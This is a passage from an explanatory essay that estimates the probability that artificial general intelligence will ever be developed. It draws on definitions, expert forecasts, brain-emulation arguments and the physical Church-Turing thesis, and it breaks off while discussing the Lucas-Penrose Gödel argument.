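# Will artificial general intelligence ever be developed? The probability, given thousands of years of civilisation and computable physics

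## What does it mean to ask whether AGI will ever be developed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do virtually every cognitive task at least as well as skilled humans, at comparable cost. A chess engine beats every human at chess but can do nothing else, whereas an AGI could draft contracts, prove theorems and learn a job it had never seen before. Researchers have pursued such machines, on and off, since the Dartmouth conference launched the field in 1956, and most of the argument about them is over when they might arrive. The question here is whether anyone will ever build AGI, assuming that civilisation lasts for thousands of years and that the laws of physics are computable, meaning that a step-by-step procedure could work out their consequences to any desired precision, given enough time and memory.

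### How high is the bar?

The ambition to build AGI is older than the term, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces to Mark Gubrud. In 1997 he used it for systems that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace people almost anywhere. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently coined the same term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, which included "a reasonable degree of self-understanding" in its definition. These early definitions mixed what a system can do with what goes on inside it.

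The definition of AGI above concerns only what a system can do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argued for this choice in *Position: Levels of AGI* after comparing nine definitions. They considered whether a machine thinks to be an interesting but separate question, and performance to be far easier to measure. Under this definition, a copy of a particular person's brain on a computer counts as AGI if it is detailed enough to behave as that brain does, but a person made cleverer by genes or implants does not. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish the moment a capability first exists from its wide deployment and its effects on society. Only first existence matters here, so a system that sits unused in a laboratory because the law forbids its release also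 counts.

Even definitions based on performance set very different standards. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled experts about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a term they coined to avoid old disputes. They defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) kept the term but required that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that matched the median accountant, the median translator and the median worker in most other professions would meet the first definition, but it would fail the second if people still did even one task better or more cheaply.

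Other definitions set an intermediate bar or measure something different. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses HLMI to mean AIs better than humans at every cognitive task, which excludes manual work. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, but explicitly not the combined skills of all experts. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that set the bar at systems able to generate $100 billion in profits, which a narrow but lucrative product could meet.

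A stricter definition of AGI can never make its development more probable, because whatever meets the strict definition also meets a looser one. The definition can greatly change the forecast date, however. Grace and colleagues found that researchers' combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for machines that beat humans at every task, but only in 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation, though the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. That 69-year gap hardly matters to whether AGI is ever developed. Morris and colleagues grade general systems by whether they match the 50th, 90th or 99th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. It is hard to picture a civilisation reaching the 50th percentile and then failing for three thousand years to reach the 90th, though this could happen if some hard limit lay between them. A higher threshold lowers the eventual probability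 only to the extent that it adds something people might never achieve, rather than something they would achieve later. Requiring "every task" does this a little, since failure at a single task is enough to miss the threshold, and requiring "virtually every" task mostly avoids the problem.

Including consciousness or real understanding in the definition makes the question especially hard to settle. The philosopher John Searle described "strong AI" as the view that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind". But scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious, as Morris and colleagues point out. Two people could watch the same machine do every desk job in the economy and disagree forever about whether it was AGI. Someone who believes that only living tissue can be conscious would put the eventual probability at zero, whatever engineers built. Google's Blaise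 Agüera y Arcas told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that many people now use the term to imply consciousness or to mean something far beyond human ability. This is partly why some people in 2026 can say that AGI has arrived while others say it is nowhere near.

### Does the bar need a single scale of intelligence?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks the idea of a bar for AGI is confused. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on the blog The Technium, he argues that intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of cognition, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel that remembers where it buried several thousand acorns beats any human at that task. Kelly also argues that human minds are not general but a peculiar product of evolution on one planet, and that any machine that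 tries to do everything will lose to machines that specialise.

The definition of AGI does not require a single scale of intelligence. A system can match skilled people on task after task without anyone combining the results into one score, just as one decathlete can beat another in all ten events without anyone measuring their overall athleticism. Burnell and colleagues propose roughly this approach, comparing AI systems with a sample of adults separately on each of ten mental faculties. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) recommends asking how generally and reliably a model performs instead of whether it is intelligent. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, do draw on a single scale, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. But someone has to choose the weights, and nobody can calculate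 the score exactly.

Kelly's better point is that a generalist machine may well lose to a specialised machine at every task. But AGI is compared with skilled humans, who also face trade-offs, and it may be a set of systems working together. Kelly notes that machines as a class already outdo any individual's physical achievements, even though no one machine beats an average person at everything. A class of machines that did the same for cognitive work would be enough to count as AGI.

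### "Ever" and "soon"

Someone can think AGI is very unlikely in the near future but quite likely eventually. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, are a good example. They estimate the probability of AI that does nearly all valuable work for under $25 an hour, robot bodies included, at a scale large enough to transform the economy. (AGI as defined in this report requires neither the robots nor the scale.) They break the forecast into ten conditions, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply the results. They then repeat the calculation for 2100.

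| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% | no longer an issue |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% | 90% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
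| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| **All together** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability of AGI at 0.4% by 2043 and, using the same method, at 41% by 2100. The estimate rises because most of the obstacles cause delay. A war in the 2030s could easily prevent AGI by 2043, but they observe that it would do so by 2100 only if it left a lasting inability to build AGI or a lasting lack of interest in it. When the question is whether AGI will ever be developed, only permanent failures lower the probability, however long the delays.

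Let F(t) be the probability that someone has built AGI by year t. F(t) can rise over time but never fall, and the eventual probability is its limit as t increases. A forecast for a particular year therefore gives a lower bound on the eventual probability, but doesn't limit how high it could be.

That final level need not be 100%, even over a very long time. It depends on whether the chance of success per century stays steady or shrinks. If the chance is 5% in every century in which nobody has yet succeeded, the total chance reaches about 92% after fifty centuries. If it starts at 5% but halves each century, because people run out of ideas or stop trying, the total never exceeds about 10%, however long civilisation lasts.

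### What the two suppositions rule out

Assuming that civilisation lasts rules out early extinction and any permanent collapse that would end the attempt to build AGI, but it does not rule out stagnation or refusal. A civilisation could last ten thousand years but stop inventing things within the first three hundred, or decide it does not want AGI. In this respect, the assumption is weaker than the one in the big expert surveys. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", as did Grace and colleagues, and that settles much of what is in dispute over the long run.

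The sensible reading of "given thousands of years of civilisation" is that nothing other than AGI ends civilisation before people have had thousands of years to try to build it. AGI might itself destroy civilisation, so if we counted only futures in which civilisation survives that long, we would exclude every future in which people build AGI and it kills them. Our estimate of the probability of AGI would then be too low.

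Supposing that physics is computable rules out another objection, that brains do something no computer could ever simulate. Genewein and colleagues similarly assume that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can simulate any physical process that uses finite resources, which they call a widely accepted conjecture. If this conjecture is true, some program behaves as a human brain does.

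Even if such a program exists, it might run too slowly to be useful. Kelly stresses that computers are equivalent only if we ignore limits on time and memory, which all real computers have. People might also never find the program, just as knowing that a safe has a combination doesn't tell anyone what the combination is.

### Possible, findable, built

So there are three ways AGI might never arrive. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) argues in corresponding stages, from what is physically possible, to what people could feasibly create, to what they will create. It illustrates the gap between the first two with Niagara Falls. The exact arrangement of water that went over the falls in the last ten minutes is possible, since it just happened, but people may never be able to reproduce it on purpose.

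The eventual probability splits in the same way:

P(AGI is ever built) = P(possible) × P(findable, if possible) × P(built, if findable)

"Possible" means that some artificial system allowed by physics would meet the definition, including its cost requirement. "Findable" means that a civilisation that kept trying, with the time and resources it has, would work out how to make such a system. "Built" means that somebody tries and finishes. The equation is exact because AGI can be built only if it is findable, and findable only if it is possible.

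A hypothetical optimist gives 98% to possible, 85% to findable and 90% to built, for a product of about 75%. A sceptic who agrees on possible and built but gives findable only 40% gets about 35%. They disagree only about findable, so more evidence about the other two factors wouldn't settle the disagreement. The product also can't exceed its smallest factor, so anyone defending 95% overall must defend at least 95% for each of the three.

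Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe two easy mistakes in multiplying probabilities. One is to forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps succeeded. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by imagining six stages with a 50% chance of survival at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages probably has a better than 50% chance of surviving the sixth, and Trump won. Avoiding this mistake for AGI means estimating P(built, if findable) for a world where sustained effort would succeed, and where partial successes would probably encourage people to continue.

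The other mistake is to overlook parallel routes. AGI could be found by copying a brain, designing a mind from theory, or searching blindly among programs, and only one of these routes has to work. If each has an independent 50% chance, the chance that at least one works is 87.5%. If all three would fail for the same reason, the chance stays at 50%. The middle factor is hard to estimate in large part because it is unclear how likely the routes are to fail together.

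### What a probability means when history runs once

The probability that AGI will ever be developed is a degree of belief, since nobody can watch a thousand civilisations for five thousand years and count how many build it. Giving AGI an eventual probability of 75% means being indifferent between two lottery tickets with the same prize, one that pays if anyone ever builds AGI and one that pays if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 75 red and 25 white balls is red. Even if the answer is already fixed, the 75% measures how strongly the available evidence supports AGI being built.

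Beliefs of this kind must still be consistent, so nobody should give AGI by 2100 a higher probability than AGI ever. In most fields we can also check a forecaster's calibration by seeing whether the things they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. We can't do this for AGI, because experts have no track record on this particular event, as Sarma and colleagues note, and skill at short-term questions may not carry over to something unprecedented. The word "ever" makes the problem worse, since developing AGI would settle the question, but there is no year in which we could conclude that it will never be developed.

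Starting from a neutral figure, such as 50%, and adjusting it doesn't work, because the figure depends on how we count the possible outcomes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders show why. Asked for the chance that a 20-sided die, weighted in some unknown way, will land on 20, one person might say 50% (it does or it doesn't) and another 5% (one face in twenty). For the die, 5% seems the better guess, but for AGI nobody knows which outcomes to count. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list twenty ways for transformative AGI to miss the 2043 deadline and two ways for it to arrive, which suggests a starting point of 9%. They acknowledge that a list with two failures and twenty successes would have suggested 91%. The estimate has to come from arguments about the three factors, and those arguments don't justify much precision. The difference between 75% and 80% matters little, but someone at 5% and someone at 95% would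 accept very different bets, and at least one of them has badly misjudged the evidence.

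## Do human brains show that a machine could be as intelligent?

Human-level intelligence is clearly possible, because humans have it. Most arguments that people could build AGI start from this fact. It is an existence proof, an example that shows something is possible, much as birds showed that things heavier than air can fly. The brain is the only known existence proof of general intelligence, as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, remarks in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026).

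AI Impacts builds the fact into a longer argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Human brains exist, so human-level intelligence is physically possible.
2. Nothing suggests that brains are near the upper limit, and machines have some advantages over them, so greater intelligence is probably possible too.
3. If such a mind is physically possible, people can probably make one.
4. It would be worth a great deal of money, so somebody probably will.

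Few people dispute that brains exist. The claim that people can make whatever physics allows here is more doubtful, but even the first step of the argument needs some care.

### One brain is not enough

No human being meets the definition of AGI. The world's best heart surgeon can't also interpret at a trade negotiation in Japanese and prove new theorems in number theory. AI Impacts points out that a single brain therefore doesn't prove that a machine could meet the definition. If a brain has room for the knowledge of only one career, a machine that could do every career would have to store far more than a brain does, and it might cost far more to run.

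The proof works if it is based on all human brains together, because humanity as a whole can do any task as well as the person who is best at it. Keeping eight billion people alive is expensive, but someone who wants a contract translated pays only for a few hours of one translator's time. If we count costs task by task, as AI Impacts does, humanity is a system that does every job at the price of human labour. The definition of AGI allows a set of systems, so AGI could also be a group of specialised systems, each about as expensive as a person.

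*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues, as Kelly does, that people are not general intelligences, and quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". That may be right, but AGI only has to match skilled people. Hassabis sets a very high bar, asking for a system that could have arrived at general relativity from what physicists knew in 1910. Einstein did that with a human brain, so the existence proof covers even this standard.

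### Waterfalls and hash functions

As the Niagara Falls example showed, something can exist without anyone being able to make another. AI Impacts gives two reasons why people may never reproduce those ten minutes of falling water. First, nobody can turn the phrase "Niagara Falls, ten minutes ago" into a list of where all the water was. Second, even with that list, nobody could place the water precisely enough, because tiny errors would grow until the copy flowed quite differently from the original.

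AI Impacts' other example is a hash function, a procedure that scrambles any input, such as a password or a book, into a short string of fixed length. Computing the string takes a fraction of a second, but cryptographers design these functions so that the only way to find an input from its string is to guess. If somebody has used a hash function to make a 256-bit string, an input that produces that string certainly exists, but finding one takes around 10^77 guesses. A computer that made a billion billion guesses a second for five thousand years would get through about 10^29 of them, so its chance of success would be about one in 10^48.

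If building a mind were like either of these tasks, thousands of years of civilisation would hardly help. AI Impacts says only that these difficulties don't appear to apply to intelligence, but there are good reasons to agree.

The Niagara task is hard because it requires one exact arrangement of water. Anyone who just wants a waterfall can make one with a pump and some rocks. AGI doesn't require an exact arrangement either, since any system that performs well enough will do. Billions of human brains work even though no two have the same wiring and every brain changes from day to day.

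The hash task is hard because an input that is wrong by one character gives a string no nearer the target than a random guess would, so failed guesses don't help the searcher get closer. With intelligence, partial success is common and useful. A chimpanzee can solve some of the problems a person can, and engineers can measure whether this year's program does more than last year's. Neuroscientists can also examine a brain directly, whereas someone trying to reverse a hash can't see the original input. Building intelligence would be more like reversing a hash if builders had to work out the mechanism only from records of what people say and do.

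The waterfall comparison does fit one ambition, copying a particular brain so exactly that the copy goes on to have the same thoughts as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical study of how people might run a brain on a computer, note that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed. So two copies of one brain would soon begin to think differently. But real brains think perfectly well despite a lot of random noise. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that if a copy's errors are smaller than this noise, it will behave in a way the original might have behaved anyway. The copy's thoughts could then differ from the original's while its skills stayed the same.

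A harder problem is how much detail a copy of a brain needs. Engineers can predict what a computer will do from its logic operations alone, ignoring the electrons, because the two levels are largely independent. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Turbulent water lacks it, so predicting the flow means simulating it down to the smallest scale. They accept that whole brain emulation, their term for running a brain on a computer, would be infeasible if brains lacked scale separation too, but they think the necessary detail probably stops somewhere above the level of atoms. The philosopher Corry Shores is less confident, arguing in *Misbehaving Machines* that noise and continuous, non-digital processes matter more than Sandberg and Bostrom allow.

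Landgrebe and Smith (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They say that simulating a brain from physics would require the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody could measure, and that no simpler model would capture everything a brain does. They add that intelligence requires the whole system to function, since drugs and mental illness can impair it badly. The particle count is a good reason not to attempt an exact copy, but it doesn't show whether a rougher one would be enough. There is little sign that intelligence depends on getting every detail of a brain right, and brains tolerate a surprising amount of damage. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children go on to talk and attend school.

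### Chalmers's emulation argument

The existence proof would be more convincing if it came with a method. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied one. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He uses "machine" to mean a complex system, such as the heart or liver, whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Emulating a machine means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behaviour. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries.

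An average human is well short of AGI. People could reach AGI by emulating the brains of many specialists, or by emulating one quick learner and training the copies for different jobs.

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect that we will be able to emulate a brain. The first is that a computer can simulate small-scale physical processes as closely as we like. This supports the claim only in principle, since the simulation might be too slow to be useful. His argument therefore depends mostly on the second reason, which is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, and he sees no limit to their progress. They still have a long way to go. They have mapped the full wiring of adult fruit fly brains, but no method can yet record every spike of every neuron in the brain of any animal, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons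 and colleagues, 2025).

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered the question of whether the brain might be too complex to simulate with a rough timetable. He thought scientists would probably simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for the rest of the brain's structure and one more for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates", but even if the work took ten times as long as he guessed, it would take only about three thousand years. The timetable fails only if part of the work is impossible or people stop doing it.

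Some cognitive scientists would object to Chalmers that copying the brain alone isn't enough. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) calls it a fallacy to assume that intelligence is all in the brain, citing evidence that even abstract concepts depend on having a body. If so, the existence proof is a brain in a body, growing up among other people. Chalmers replies that builders can give an AI a robot body and company, or simulate the body and surroundings along with the brain. This makes the project bigger and more expensive, but not different in kind.

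### What counts as a defeater?

The phrase "absent defeaters" could easily make the argument empty. A 2009 post on the blog Rationally Speaking, written after Chalmers gave a talk on the subject, took it to mean "absent anything that may get in the way". On that reading, Chalmers argued only that there will be AI unless something stops it.

His published definition is narrower. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a worldwide ban or a lack of interest could each be a defeater. A brain too complicated for anyone to emulate would not be one, because we would never have had the capacity. It would instead make the argument's second premise false.

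Of the three factors set out earlier, the second premise concerns whether AGI is findable, while defeaters affect whether anyone builds it. Chalmers admits that the line between the premise and the defeaters is blurry. If emulating a brain took more energy than a civilisation could ever gather, we could say either that the civilisation lacked the capacity or that it had the capacity but was in unfavourable circumstances. The eventual probability is the same either way, provided that we count the energy shortage only once.

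Chalmers uses the term "defeaters" for things that could prevent the development of artificial general intelligence. He divides them into situational defeaters, such as disasters, and motivational ones, such as a decision not to build it. Over thousands of years, the motivational ones matter more, because most disasters would only delay development.

### Does the argument depend on materialism?

Materialism, the view that everything is physical, including minds, makes the existence proof simpler. If the mind is just the brain at work, a machine that does everything the brain does leaves nothing out. Assuming that physics is computable isn't enough by itself to establish this. If a soul sometimes affected the neurons, a perfect simulation of the brain's physics would omit those effects and might behave quite differently from the person.

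A materialist can still reject the conclusion. Landgrebe and Smith call their position a version of strict materialism, and they deny that AGI is possible because they think nobody can obtain the right models.

A non-materialist can also accept that an emulated brain would behave like the original. Many dualists believe that consciousness is more than the brain's physical activity, but that physical causes account for everything a person says and does. They should expect an emulated tax adviser to give the same advice as the original, even if they doubt that it feels anything, and the definition of AGI requires only the advice. Sandberg and Bostrom call materialism "a convenient but not necessary assumption", and they think that emulating a person well enough to do a human job requires no strong metaphysical assumptions. Chalmers himself is sympathetic to some forms of dualism.

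On a view associated with Descartes, something non-physical changes what the brain does. If nobody could emulate or create that non-physical thing, human-level AI might be impossible. Chalmers sees little evidence for this view, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

Someone who believes in souls of this kind can still think AGI is possible. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the computing pioneer Alan Turing (1950) considered the objection that God gives souls to people and not to machines. He replied that this limits God's power, since God could presumably give a soul to an elephant, or to a machine, if the body were suitable. Engineers would then, like parents, be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". Turing said he was unimpressed by theological arguments on either side, and *God, souls, and Turing* defends the objection as stronger than he thought.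 But the objection works only if souls affect how well people think and no machine could have a soul or a substitute for one. Someone who gives the first claim a 4% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first is true, should lower their probability that AGI is possible by only two percentage points.

Machine consciousness is more contentious than machine performance, but many experts think it is possible too. In the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median respondent gave a 90% probability that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle, and the most common answer was 100%. Respondents who answered 0% could still have believed that AGI is possible.

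### Are brains the upper limit?

AI Impacts argues that superhuman AI is possible, so it also has to show that minds can be better than ours. Machines already play Go far better than any human, but some tasks leave little or no room for improvement. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and superhuman skill at choosing lunch from a menu would bring little benefit, though a machine could at least choose faster or more cheaply. Brains also evolved under limits that engineers don't face, since they had to run on scarce food and fit inside a head small enough to be born.

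Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares brains with computer hardware, using figures mostly from a book by Nick Bostrom. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at two billion cycles a second, about ten million times as fast. Signals in the brain travel at no more than a few hundred metres a second, and light in an optical cable travels about a million times faster. Computers can also be much larger than brains, since they don't have to fit in a skull and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse.

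Signal speed also limits how big a brain could usefully be. *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic* (2018) argues that faster signals let more neurons work in step. In one cycle of a rhythm that repeats 40 times a second, a signal travelling at 100 metres a second covers 2.5 metres, while light in a vacuum covers 7,500 kilometres.

These ratios overstate how much faster a machine could think. A neuron combines signals from thousands of connections before it fires, which takes a chip many clock ticks to imitate. Adding processors doesn't always help either. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) cites Amdahl's law, under which n processors speed up a task by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n), where f is the share of the work they can do in parallel. If f is 95%, even a million processors can't make the task more than twenty times faster.

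The biggest advantage of digital minds may be that they can be copied. Sotala notes that a child takes nine months to gestate and another two or three decades to become productive. Raising one in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, according to Sotala. Copying a digital mind would take little time and cost nothing beyond the hardware to run it. A company could spend a hundred billion dollars training one artificial lawyer and spread the cost over ten million copies, at $10,000 each.

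Brains are far more energy-efficient than computers. The physicist Lawrence Krauss calculated in 2015 that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of all the power humanity used. A brain uses 10 or 20 watts. If computers always needed terawatts to match a brain, no emulated brain could meet the cost requirement in the definition of AGI. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) replies that few AI developers expect to keep using the same kind of hardware. The brain is also evidence against a permanent limit, since it shows that physics allows human-level thought on 10 or 20 watts.

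A machine doesn't have to beat brains at anything to be AGI. It could be as slow as a brain, no larger, and take twenty years to train, and it would still be AGI if it did people's cognitive work as well as they do at a similar price. If human brains were the best minds physics allows, AGI would still be possible, though superhuman AI would not. Machines' advantages do leave some room for inefficiency. A clumsy design that wastes most of its computing power might still match a person if it can run on a million times as many switches.

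### Don't people already build brains?

People create human-level intelligence all the time by having children. Someone might conclude that AGI is a trivial achievement, or that we already know people can build it.

Children don't count as AGI because they aren't artificial. Turing also had to exclude people when he defined "machine". He wanted to allow every kind of engineering but exclude "men born in the usual manner". He considered requiring the engineers to be all of one sex, then realised that they might still grow a complete person from a single skin cell. He thought that would be a great feat of biology, but that nobody would call it constructing a thinking machine. In the end he allowed only digital computers.

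Having children doesn't show that people can build other kinds of mind either. Parents start a process that evolution produced, and it works whether or not they understand it. They can't adjust it to get a child who thinks a hundred times faster or who already knows Japanese. Chalmers similarly says that better sex wouldn't produce baby geniuses. AI Impacts also accepts that being able to make human brains doesn't straightforwardly mean that people can make anything else as intelligent.

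But reproduction counts against the comparison with Niagara Falls. The human genome has about three billion letters, less than a gigabyte of data, and doesn't list the position of every neuron. Yet with a working cell to read it, a womb, food and some years of company, it produces an intelligent person. Well over a hundred million people are born this way each year, under very varied conditions. If intelligence depended on getting each neuron exactly right, the genome could hardly produce even one intelligent person.

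## What follows if the laws of physics are computable?

Human brains show that physics allows human-level intelligence, but a brain is not a computer. This difference matters much less if the laws of physics are computable, because a computer could then simulate a brain to any desired accuracy. That the laws of physics are computable is a claim about nature, and people often confuse it with an older and better-supported claim about mathematics.

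### Three claims with similar names

In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing wanted to define exactly what a clerk with paper, pencil and unlimited time could calculate by following a list of instructions that required no insight. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate all of it. Other mathematicians defined step-by-step calculation in different ways, and all their definitions covered the same set of problems. This agreement is good evidence for the thesis, though Turing considered every argument for it an appeal to intuition.

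The physical Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system, such as a candle flame or a brain, to any chosen degree of accuracy. It could be false even if the original thesis is true, because nature might do things that no person could calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* warns against defending the physical thesis by citing the agreement among the mathematicians' definitions, since they all defined what a person could work out by rote.

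In *Physical Computability Theses*, Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three versions of the physical computability thesis. The modest version covers only physical devices that compute, the bold version covers all finite physical systems, and the super-bold version covers every question about a system's behaviour. The bold version requires that a computer be able to work out where the planets will be on any given date, which might be possible even if no procedure could settle whether they will ever fly apart. The bold version is enough for AGI, because a client needs a lawyer's answer by a certain date, not a proof about everything the lawyer will ever say.

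In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed the stronger principle that some universal machine can simulate every finite physical system perfectly, not just closely. A Turing machine can't do this if physics is continuous, because a continuous system has more possible states than the machine has possible inputs. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, with this as the universal machine, his principle is compatible with quantum theory.

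Deutsch showed that a quantum computer calculates exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine, and is only faster at some tasks. Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, note that a person could simulate a quantum computer with pen and paper, though very inefficiently. So if an approximate simulation is enough, the kind of computer affects how long the work takes but not whether a suitable program exists.

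### Why think that physics is computable?

The logician Robin Gandy gave an argument in 1980 that starts from a few assumptions about the world. In the form that Arrighi and Dowek give it, it goes roughly like this:

1. Divide space into equal cubes. If a finite region can hold only a finite amount of information, each cube has a finite number of possible states.
2. If influences travel at a limited speed, a cube's state a moment from now depends only on its present state and those of nearby cubes.
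3. A finite table can therefore list what happens next for every combination of nearby states.
4. If the laws are the same everywhere and at all times, one table is enough for the whole of space.
5. If only finitely many cubes have anything going on in them at the start, a computer can apply the table to each of them, moment after moment, for as long as it likes.

Quantum theory conflicts with the first step, since even the simplest quantum system has infinitely many possible states. Arrighi and Dowek repair the argument by assuming instead that any measurement of a finite region has only finitely many possible results (and by adding a technical restriction on the numbers that describe its state). They also show that Gandy's original proof needs all its assumptions. For instance, if the laws changed from moment to moment, the pattern of changes could encode the answers to the halting problem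 (whether any given program will eventually stop), which no Turing machine can solve.

There is some independent support for the assumption of finite information. Deutsch cites a result from the theory of black holes, on which a system enclosed by a surface of area A has at most

N = exp(Ac³/4ħG)

distinguishable states, where c is the speed of light, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and G is the gravitational constant. For a sphere 20 centimetres across, which is big enough to hold a brain, specifying one of these states takes about 10^68 bits. That is a ridiculous amount of information, but it is finite.

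Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* points out that nobody has derived Deutsch's principle from the laws of physics, partly because nobody knows how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that all three versions of the physical thesis are open empirical questions.

### From computable physics to a program

Given the supposition, the argument for a program that behaves like a person is short:

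1. A brain, along with whatever parts of the body and surroundings its thinking depends on, is a finite physical system.
2. If physics is computable, then for any such system and any level of precision, some program works out how the system changes from a given starting state.
3. At some level of precision, the program's errors are smaller than the random disturbances that brains already put up with.
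4. So some program, given the equivalent of what a person sees and hears, produces the signals that the person's brain might have sent to the muscles.
5. Connected to a screen and a loudspeaker, that program does desk work as well as the person does.

We can't expect more than "might have" in the fourth step. Deutsch counts a simulation as perfect if its outputs have the same probabilities as the original system's, even if the two differ on a particular occasion.

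If we repeat the argument for people in other occupations, we get a set of programs that together have all the abilities AGI requires, though they might cost too much.

### What the supposition leaves open

Many computable problems are not tractable, meaning that solving them would take more time or memory than anyone could supply. A full quantum description of n particles, each with two possible states, generally takes 2^n numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10^90 numbers, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. An ordinary computer could never simulate more than a tiny part of a brain this way.

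The extended Church-Turing thesis is a separate, stronger claim about efficiency. According to it, if a device solves a problem in T steps, a Turing machine can solve it in at most T^k steps, where k is a fixed number for that problem. With k = 3, a thousand steps would become at most a billion, which a modern computer can easily handle. But quantum computers may well be counterexamples, and physics could be computable even if the extended thesis is false. A program probably doesn't have to track every particle in a brain to behave like one, but that depends on how brains work, and computable physics doesn't guarantee it.

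The program also needs a starting state, and computable laws don't give anyone a way to measure it. Copeland and Shagrir discuss an idealised system, a particle bouncing between mirrors, in which any error in the initial measurement doubles every round. Predicting even roughly where the particle will be after a hundred rounds would require measuring its starting position to about one part in 10^30. An emulated brain doesn't have to predict what the original will do, but a scan would still have to capture whatever stores the person's skills. Landgrebe and Smith also use their objection about unmeasurable particles against Deutsch's principle.

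The existence of a program also doesn't help anyone recognise it. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a property that some programs have and others lack. So nobody could build a perfect intelligence detector that works on every possible program. This matters less than it might seem, because developers could test programs and choose one that does well, just as employers do with job applicants without proving that they will be competent in every situation.

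Deutsch keeps these issues apart. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website (2012), he argued that AGI must be possible because computation is universal, but also that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He thought it lacked a philosophical idea about how minds create explanations. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and AI*, he said in a talk that AGI is "inevitable but very hard", though inevitability is a much stronger claim than his principle supports.

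### Does Gödel's theorem show that minds aren't computers?

Some people think human thought is evidence that the laws of physics are not computable. The philosopher J.R. Lucas argued this in 1961 using a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel showed that for any system F of axioms and mechanical rules of proof that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, we can write an arithmetical sentence, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F is consistent, it can't prove G, and so G is true.

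Lucas claimed that a human mathematician can see that G is true, although F can't prove it. A computer that proves theorems is equivalent to some system F, so whichever computer we pick, the mathematician can do something it can't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that if Lucas is right, nobody could build a machine of this kind with the same cognitive abilities as a human.

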